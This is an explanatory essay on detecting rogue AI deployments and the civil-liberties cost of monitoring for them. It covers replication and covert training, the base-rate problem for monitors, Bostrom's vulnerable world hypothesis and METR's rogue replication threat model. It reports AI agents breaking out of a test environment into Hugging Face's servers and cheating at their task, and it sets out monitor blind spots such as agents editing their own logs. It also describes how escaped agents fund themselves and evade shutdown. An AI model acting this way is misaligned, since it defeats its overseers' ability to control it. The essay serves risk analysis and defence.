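# Detecting rogue AI deployments and what the monitoring would cost in civil liberties

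## What a rogue AI deployment is and how one could be noticed

A rogue AI deployment is an AI system that runs without the permission or control of those entitled to control it. It may have escaped from its developer, a thief may have copied it, or a malicious operator may have set it up. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced the concept to sort possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve such a deployment.

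Much AI safety research aims at aligned AI, which reliably does what its legitimate operators intend. One company's success at this would not make a rival's less carefully trained systems safe, or a copy in the hands of a criminal group. The company would also still be exposed to its own insiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a malicious insider could hijack a well-behaved model and have it send its weights, the numbers that make it up, to a foreign government.

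In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes "profound disagreements" among AI scientists about how likely AI is to slip out of control, and notes that some of them regard the worry as a distraction. Part of the case for detection holds regardless, because someone could release a rogue AI on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release self-replicating agents from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to manage a deliberate release. In either case, someone outside careful AI companies has to notice the agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument for outside monitoring furthest with his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some attainable level of technology devastates civilization by default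 unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights step by step until the output improves. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and copying them leaves the original in place, so a theft may leave nothing missing. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out a task of many steps with little supervision.

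Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips and machine time. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In a hypothetical example, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds (about 116 days). A law can set a compute threshold, a total above which a duty to report applies. A training project on the scale of the example is physically hard to hide, but one copy of a finished model is not, because running it takes much less compute. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) observes that some models run on one machine, and that an agent that relies on a commercial provider's model for its reasoning can operate from a consumer laptop.

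### Three things to look for

In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing power, runs copies of itself on it and keeps them going without human help. A working copy needs the model's weights and, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the application code and the runtime environment, meaning the surrounding software that the model needs in order to run. The paper lists excessive use of resources and disruption of other services among the possible effects, and a machine's owner might notice either. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), replication could lead to a population of agents that outlives its original task and that no party has the authority to shut down across all the systems it has reached.

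It is unclear whether current systems could do this. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that agents could not yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques. They based this on a 2025 assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which may be out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that frontier agents (those built on the most capable models) have already attempted self-replication in controlled evaluations.

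Anomalous use of compute is any use of chips that their owner did not authorise or that an account's stated business does not explain. It can be a sign of a rogue deployment, but it often has an innocent cause. The data security company Forcepoint, whose research appears in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, warns that a badly configured automation or a long AI session can run up large costs with no attacker involved. An intruder with stolen credentials can also run up costs that the customer has to pay. Forcepoint has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but it plausibly observes that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance departments rarely look at how agents work, so the people who could recognise misuse in a bill rarely see it.

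Covert training means training an AI model while hiding it from those entitled to know. The offender is a company or a state, and its AI may be obedient. A secret training run does the same computation as an open one, so an inspector has to compare records, such as the chips a manufacturer delivered against the chips the owner reported. Compute is called declared if the owner has reported its use to an inspector, and undeclared if the owner has hidden it.

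### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

By autumn 2026, the term "rogue AI" was widely used, but for quite different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut puts the yearly damage in the trillions of dollars but considers the problem largely manageable because defenders find and repair many weaknesses in time. Breaking out means that an AI system leaves the enclosure in which its developer runs it. In a full escape, the system keeps running somewhere beyond the developer's reach. In insider infiltration, an AI system would work against an organisation from a trusted position within it.

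In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened. He called full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". His running example is a mid-2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objects to calling that attack "rogue". He told Scientific American that the system had done what its testers asked and had cheated to do it. His objection concerns motive, but OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated and for a time did not control where they went. Motive also matters little for detection, because a server log records the break-in whatever the reason for it.

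Sourbut's types match the three targets only loosely. An AI can replicate beyond the developer's own machines only after a full escape. A break-in has a victim, whose logs can be checked. Insider infiltration is harder to notice, because the AI acts only through access that the organisation granted, and the network traffic and bills may look entirely normal. Bollinger and colleagues conclude the same about a similar scenario, which they call institutional compromise. They would look in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings for signs that decisions have drifted from what the institution wanted.

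### Who holds which record

All of this activity needs machines, and somebody sells, powers, connects or rents out those machines.

| Record | What it can give away | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, deliveries and locations | Covert training on undeclared chips | Chip makers, dealers, data-centre owners, export authorities |
| Electricity use and heat | A large training run at an unreported site | Utilities; states with sensors |
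| Payments and cloud bills | Anomalous use of compute; replication that somebody pays for | Cloud providers, their customers, banks |
| Network traffic | Break-ins; copying of weights; agents that call a model elsewhere | Cloud and internet providers, victims |
| Logs of what a model did and wrote | Nearly any misconduct by an agent | Developers and the firms that deploy agents |
| Text and code on public websites | Agents that communicate or work in the open | Site owners, and anybody who looks |

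Records of chips and power use are best suited to detecting large projects. Power readings can justify an inspection by showing that a building runs a great many machines, but they don't show what those machines compute. Such records are nearly useless for finding a lone agent, and payment records help little either. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day at a cost of about $75, and add that an escaped agent might not pay at all.

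One study in open-source intelligence, the gathering of evidence from publicly available material, focuses mainly on how much an outsider can see. It draws on 14 interviews with practitioners and a reading of the literature to list 12 observable traces, each rated for feasibility and value. Transcripts of odd behaviour that users post online are rated high on both. Signs that a system is replicating across infrastructure are rated high for value but low for feasibility, and their feasibility becomes high only if a regulator can compel access.

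The paper calls traffic to the few cloud providers that serve frontier models the most reliable detection point now available, because an agent that depends on such a model must contact a provider at every step of its reasoning. It also says that monitors can use this traffic without privileged access. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which rates the feasibility as medium and concedes that ordinary developers generate so much of the same traffic that only unusual scale or timing stands out. In practice, the providers and network operators are the ones who can see the traffic. If the agent uses a downloaded model on private hardware, even they see little, and an outsider sees almost nothing.

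Text is the record that outsiders can examine most easily. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It counted 698 credible incidents related to scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals while avoiding human oversight. That is about 0.4 percent, but users choose which conversations to post, so the figure does not measure how often deployed systems misbehave. These AI systems were also not operating on their own in the wild. Outside researchers have also found roughly 18,000 messages from AI agents on an obscure German wiki page, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

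Only private parties have more detailed data than this. Only the developer has logs of a model it has not released. Firms that deploy agents may also keep logs. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, told ITPro (*After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*) that if a firm lacks good monitoring, its agents could well misbehave without the firm noticing.

### Why rare events are hard to detect

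Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud provider has 10 million accounts and that 10 of them run rogue AI. The base rate, meaning the share of monitored cases that are real violations, is one in a million. The provider's detector catches 99 percent of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent ones. It will catch practically all of the 10 rogue accounts, but it will also produce about 10,000 false positives. A flagged account therefore has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being rogue.

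In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of rogue accounts that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags, then

P(rogue, given a flag) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.001), or about 0.001. Raising *s* from 99 to 100 percent would barely change this. For half of the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the example's already optimistic figure.

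Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) traces to 1973 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *PreAct-Bench* tests monitors that try to predict an agent's misconduct before it happens. To account for the fallacy, it assumes that 8 percent of cases are bad, using the rate of malicious user queries as the closest available proxy. At that base rate, the imaginary cloud provider's detector would be right about 99 times in 100. A good score on such a test is very weak evidence of how the same detector would do on a whole population.

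According to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), another test of monitors, too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who oversee the system. If each flag took an hour to investigate, 10,000 flags would occupy one investigator for more than five years. A second test could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would cut the 10,000 false positives to about 10 and keep nearly all the rogue accounts. But errors are seldom so independent. A researcher who runs strange automated jobs at three in the morning will probably look strange to both tests. The second test also usually involves a closer look at each flagged account, so thousands of innocent customers lose some privacy in the search for ten guilty ones.

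The 99 percent figure is also doubtful. A provider can estimate false positives by running its detector on ordinary customers, but it needs known rogue cases to estimate misses. When Bollinger and colleagues published their framework, they had not validated it against any real incident because they judged that nobody had confirmed one. The attack on Hugging Face came the following month, but a handful of cases is still too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

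Ordinary faults are common. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, but that he himself was 98 percent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that investigations pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

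### Four questions for any monitoring scheme

Schemes for detecting rogue AI differ so much that it helps to compare them by asking the same questions about each: what it monitors, whose private information it exposes, what it misses, and who oversees the monitoring.

The choice of what to monitor matters because some records reveal far more about a person's life than others. A chatbot transcript may reveal an illness or a love affair, while a count of chips in a warehouse reveals nobody's opinions.

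Monitoring can expose people to different degrees. In the example above, a machine scans 10 million accounts and investigators open about 10,000 of them, so a critic who counts scans will get a figure about a thousand times larger than a defender of the same system who counts human readings. A know-your-customer check, which requires a business to establish who its customer is before serving them, makes every customer give a name but doesn't require anyone to look at what the customer does.

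In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University gave four examples of what monitors miss: slow attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only at the group level, an agent editing its own logs, and the use of an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended. Monitors can also fail by catching an agent too late. *StepShield* (2026), which scores monitors on how early they catch an agent, warns that widely used monitors based on fixed text patterns give false confidence. Monitoring cloud providers will also miss whatever runs on private machines.

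The last question arises because the party with the best records of an incident is often the one that must account for it. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens calls the companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents plausible but says the public cannot fully verify them. He understands why a developer would not publish the details of its enclosure, but he thinks more reviewers would find more faults. Giving the records to a government would remove the developer's conflict of interest but risk function creep, the spread of a monitoring system to purposes other than its original one. Logs that an agency collected to find escaped AI would also contain the questions millions of people had asked a chatbot.

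## Bostrom's argument for surveillance in a vulnerable world

A government that wants private records to find rogue AI needs a reason that outweighs the danger of function creep. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers one of the most far-reaching reasons. It argues that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that only close monitoring of everyone would prevent it. Bostrom mentions AI as one possible source of danger, but most of his examples concern nuclear weapons and biology, so whether the argument applies to rogue AI is a separate question.

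### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

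Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

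In that world Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. Other physicists will have the same idea, and to persuade them not to publish he has to tell them why. The government can close the physics departments, but the students will wonder why, and some will work it out. It can seize batteries and glass, but some people will hide theirs. Then somebody destroys a city, perhaps for money or revenge, or just to see what happens. Bostrom expects that the authorities would eventually punish possession of forbidden materials with measures as harsh as execution on the spot, and rely on paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

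### The semi-anarchic default condition

The hypothesis itself says that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
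- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population.

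He distinguishes four types of vulnerability and names each after an imaginary case. ("Strangelets" refers to a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.)

| Type | What goes wrong | What could stabilize the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction | Preventive policing, with global governance if some states refuse to police |
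| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors, usually states, gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Global governance |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global governance; more surveillance only where the damage is hard to observe |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident | More caution before use, provided that no incautious user follows |

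Bostrom's case for mass surveillance depends mainly on "easy nukes", technologies that make moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. He imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. The technology would qualify if the weapon were a germ that kills billions after a single release, but it might not if the weapon were one bulky nuclear bomb with a yield of a few kilotons, because most cities would probably survive.

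### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Bostrom argues for preventive policing by ruling out alternatives. Halting all technological development would require people everywhere to stop inventing, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour holding back particular technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause a catastrophe, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), which is 10 percent of a three-order range and 5 percent of a six-order range.

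Narrower measures also have gaps. Censorship does not stop a second scientist from making the same discovery. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for glass. The threat of punishment does not deter people who accept their own death. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which in 2019 would have meant more than 7,700 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city, the police would have to stop them while they were still preparing, because catching nearly all of them afterwards would not be enough. That would require monitoring everybody, since the police could not know in advance who these people were.

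### The freedom tag and its cost

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Cameras and microphones on the tag send encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and activities. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both AI and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

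Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year falls to around $140, the whole world population could be continuously monitored for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He does not claim that it cost $140 in 2019. Monitoring 7.7 billion people at that price would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1 percent of world output adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly above 1 percent at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would also suppress ordinary crime. This saving depends on using the tags for much more than preventing catastrophes, so the economic case includes function creep from the start.

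The tags would also produce false positives. Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, even that ratio requires a detector that wrongly flags at most about one innocent person in 10,000. The imaginary cloud provider's detector would miss that standard by a factor of ten. Continuous monitoring makes the standard harder to meet, because each day adds another chance of a false positive for every wearer.

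### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

Critics often treat the Panopticon as Bostrom's recommendation, partly because of the policy summary at the head of his paper. There he writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls of the easy-nukes kind would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone invents the technology. He is more guarded in the body of the paper, where he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Other considerations could outweigh this reason, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He also warns that his brief treatment of the counterarguments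 does not mean he finds them weak.

Bostrom himself names several dangers of surveillance and world government. Surveillance could protect despotic regimes from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who believe everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that anything better was possible.

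Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a particular danger appears before building a surveillance system, since a reliable one would take many years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build it early and keep it on standby, but he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler would only have to switch on. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate and limiting each official to the information needed for a legitimate purpose. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

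For practical purposes, Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures. His examples from biology are tracking key materials, running background checks in certain laboratories, and setting stricter know-your-customer rules for suppliers. These are much closer than the freedom tag to the schemes now under discussion for AI.

### Where rogue AI fits

According to Bostrom, whether the police could intercept a dangerous act depends on how long it takes, how observable it is, and whether observers can distinguish it from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. For AI, these factors depend on whether the danger lies in training a model or in running one.

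A frontier training run needs so many chips and so much power that inspectors can look for it without watching individuals. In this respect it is much closer to enriching uranium than to making a bomb from a battery and glass, as in Bostrom's thought experiment. As long as a dangerous system can come only from such a project and is kept secure afterwards, the vulnerable world hypothesis does not support monitoring individuals. Domestic surveillance also does not help if the secret project belongs to a state, because that state would run the surveillance. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligent AI as a safe-first-strike vulnerability. In such a race, the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a less cautious rival. Bostrom's remedy for this type of vulnerability is global governance.

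A leaked model that runs on modest hardware is much closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Many people own a suitable computer for ordinary reasons, just as they own glass and batteries, and outsiders can see little of what it does.

The comparison is limited because a nuclear bomb does its damage at once, whereas an agent usually has to break into systems, obtain money or machines, or persuade people first, and its victims may notice. The attack on Hugging Face left traces on the company's servers and did far less damage than the destruction of a city. Someone who uses a leaked model to design a germ still needs laboratory materials. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. That would limit the surveillance to those companies and their customers.

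A simple model shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose that *N* people are able to run a dangerous system, that each of them has a probability *p* of trying to cause a catastrophe with it, and that each attempt has a probability *q* of getting past society's defences. If the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*.

Let *p*, the probability that a person with access attempts to cause a catastrophe, be one in a million. If only 1,000 people have access, the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most 0.1 percent, even with no defences. If 100 million people have a suitable computer and a copy of the model, about 100 will try. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then about 63 percent if defences stop 99 percent of attempts, and about 1 percent if they stop 99.99 percent. These inputs are invented, and real attempts would not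 be independent, because a weakness that one attacker finds is open to others until somebody repairs it.

The compute needed to run a dangerous system largely determines *N*, and the state of defences determines *q*. Bostrom's argument applies to AI only if three conditions hold. First, a system capable of catastrophe must run on hardware that very many people own, and its weights must be obtainable. Second, defences must remain weak enough for a few dozen or a few hundred attempts to cause a catastrophe, even though defenders can run larger models on far more machines. Third, the preparations must not leave enough trace at places such as cloud providers, laboratory suppliers or the systems under attack, because otherwise monitoring those places would be sufficient. The first condition becomes easier to meet as the compute needed for a given capability falls, but it is much less clear whether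 the other two will hold.

If an AI escapes on its own initiative, *p* depends on how often the system misbehaves rather than on how many people want a catastrophe. That rate could be far higher than one in a million, and copies with the same weights may well misbehave in the same circumstances. The freedom tag is badly suited to this case. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, since the tags would show them everything people type and see on their screens. But an agent that runs unattended in a data centre uses no keyboard or screen. The tags might catch a person who sets up a rogue deployment, but there may be nobody to film once it is running, or if it began with an escape.

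### Doubts about the danger

The strength of Bostrom's argument depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that it cannot be tested in the usual way because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He held something like this view for most of his life but now doubts it.

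To explain his doubt, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understand enough chemistry, any of them could light the sand with a little oxygen and a strong spark. It would burn hot enough to draw more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. If the chemistry works, the example shows that a civilization could live with such a danger for a long time without suspecting it, but not how likely Earth is to have a similar hidden danger.

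Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want a global catastrophe. Terrorists usually have a goal, so a government may be able to negotiate with them. Cults that want to end the world are smaller and probably less competent, and only members who also have the knowledge and the means matter. Brewer adds that very destructive acts already seem feasible but still haven't happened. Bostrom would reply that a few such people are enough if the technology is easy to use. He cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Brewer is probably right about technologies that still demand skill and organisation, as most do today. The objection is weaker for rogue AI, because a system can escape without anyone wanting it to.

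### Doubts about the remedy

Brewer argues that universal surveillance would discourage unconventional thought even with honest officials and democratic consent. Without those conditions, she sees a real risk of lasting totalitarian rule. Governments that had built the system to prevent catastrophes would have a strong incentive to use it against lesser crimes, and some would use it against peaceful protest. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, because a government with the power to prevent a disaster might not use it for that purpose.

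Bostrom partly answers the worry about totalitarianism. He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and he thinks some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to protect against easy-nukes technologies. This reply is persuasive only if such a technology is fairly likely. Otherwise a society would increase its risk of tyranny, which has many historical examples, to guard against a hypothetical technology.

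Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this possibility after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance could produce more would-be destroyers and then seem to justify more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but his central example is fictional and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even doubling the residual would raise the risk only modestly.

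Nielsen shares the revulsion at freedom tags but does not think that all surveillance has to be oppressive. He calls for research on "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. His reason is that proposals for provably safe AI help only if good actors build the most powerful systems, whereas surveillance could also cover bad actors. Existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have seldom divided the work among parties with different motives, which he finds encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of its targets, yet serious abuse seems rare. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Nielsen himself says, Apple does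 not have the power of life and death over him, whereas the Stasi could have people arrested, as could the agency that ran Bostrom's system.

### Mapping dangerous technologies first

Ćirković thinks Bostrom accepts too readily that technologies are drawn from the urn at random. A car owner whose engine fails goes to a mechanic, who knows what each part does and which ones tend to break, rather than monitoring every part day and night. Similarly, Ćirković argues, researchers could map how technologies depend on one another, identify the dangerous branches, and help governments steer away from them before considering a Panopticon. He points to existing forecasting methods that rank technologies by many criteria at once, but admits that a comprehensive map is a long way off.

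Bostrom allows that people often get some warning of a dangerous invention, as if the balls had different textures that hinted at their colour. But a map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone looking for one, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread harmful information. Nielsen suspects that this has already happened with AI, where early warnings of the dangers seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies. Mapping is still more practical for rogue AI than for unknown physics, because researchers already know many of the routes to it, such as large training runs and stolen weights, so inspectors can concentrate on chips and developers rather than the general public.

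### Defence as an alternative to detection

Better defences could make some monitoring unnecessary. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for them in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to accelerate technologies that protect people, an approach he calls "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He objects to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely (quoted in Unchained).

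In the model above, defence lowers *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A company that repairs a flaw in its servers keeps out a rogue agent no matter who launched it, without identifying or following anyone.

Bostrom supports a similar principle, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He thinks it can delay the danger but cannot solve cases in which destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Tabarrok, who is more hopeful, expects dangerous inventions to have antidotes, such as vaccines and protective equipment against engineered germs, and argues that faster progress in many fields would produce them sooner. But whether every dangerous invention has an affordable antidote is the point in dispute. Once invented, a defence must also be in place wherever an attacker might strike, since the attacker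 may need to succeed only once.

Nielsen notes that markets undersupply safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, and that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to fix this. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their systems do, including harm from models they release openly. Buterin writes that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unique care.

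Defence would still involve some detection. Bostrom's examples of protective technology include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and tools for finding secret weapons programmes. These detect germs and installations, and need much less information about private lives than a freedom tag collects. The nearest equivalents for rogue AI are alarms on the servers that an agent might attack and inspections of large clusters of chips.

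## METR's scenario of AI agents that copy and fund themselves

Bostrom's argument for watching individuals could apply to AI only if a dangerous system kept running where its developer could not switch it off. In November 2024, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, described how that might happen. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, sets out five stages: a model spreads beyond its developer, acquires compute, multiplies, avoids shutdown and causes harm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

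Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, yet METR lowered the priority of this threat. These judgements are compatible because several ordinary obstacles in a row can stop most attempts, even if none is decisive. If the chances are independent, an agent with a 60 percent chance of passing each of the four stages before harm would pass all four about 13 percent of the time. An agent that failed could try again unless somebody had noticed the failure.

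### The records at each stage

The people whose privacy is at stake change as a model moves away from its developer.

| Stage | Records an investigator could use | Whose information they expose |
|---|---|---|
| The model spreads | The developer's access logs and outgoing traffic; download records for published weights | The developer's staff; everyone who downloads a published model |
| It acquires compute | Server rentals, chip sales, logs and bills of hacked machines | Cloud customers, chip buyers, the machines' owners and users |
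| It grows in number | Payments, fraud reports, new rentals | Account holders and the people they trade with |
| It avoids shutdown | Traffic between copies, providers' records in several countries | Anyone who uses the same networks |
| It causes harm | Logs of the systems under attack | The victims' staff and customers |

Theft of the weights is the easiest stage to monitor without intruding on the public. A large model's weights are very large files, so the developer can look for unusual transfers in its own traffic, which mostly means monitoring its employees. This does not help if the developer publishes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put freely available models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. A malicious operator who can wait that long can download a comparable model instead of stealing one. A list of everyone who downloaded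 a popular model would consist almost entirely of researchers, companies and hobbyists.

An AI agent that funds itself must earn enough to pay for the machines it runs on. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent costs $75 a day, so 1,000 of them would cost about $27 million a year. A bank or cloud provider might notice that much money in one account, but would find it much harder to detect across many small ones. Fraud reports are the least intrusive payment record, because victims choose to submit them. Searching everyone's transactions for customers who might be AI agents would expose the finances of people who have nothing to do with AI.

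Some agents might pay nothing for computing power. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites the precedent of cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that hijacked computers in this way would leave no rental contract or payment record of its own. The evidence would be in the owner's bills and server logs, which the owner can normally inspect without involving the police. Chip sales would reveal a rogue population only if it bought hardware in bulk.

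An investigator who has found one copy can follow its connections to others, which exposes only the machines that copy contacted. Without such a lead, the investigator would have to search the traffic of whole networks. Detection therefore tends to intrude further on privacy with each stage that goes unnoticed, until the agents attack someone who has logs and a reason to share them.

### How much detection would be enough

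A population of agents grows only if agents copy themselves faster than they run out of money, lose access to their machines, or get shut down by defenders. Crawley and Tanaka model this balance with equations from ecology. They count an agent as part of the population only if it is running and can help add more.

Suppose that each of *N* agents makes one attempt per round, that an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, that a success adds κ agents on average, and that the population loses a fraction μ of its members per round. If the agents work independently, the expected change per round is

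*N*(κ*q* − μ).

The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ, however large it already is.

Agents that share discoveries may do better in larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka also consider a population that makes one joint attempt per round, with a probability of success of

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β).

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a test group of *N*₀ agents, and β measures how much extra members help. A joint success adds κ agents for every existing one. The population now has a critical size,

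*N*_crit = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

A population smaller than this size shrinks and a larger one grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents. They look safe because they succeed 10 percent of the time and would need to succeed 20 percent of the time to maintain their numbers. But if β is 0.035, a population of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow.

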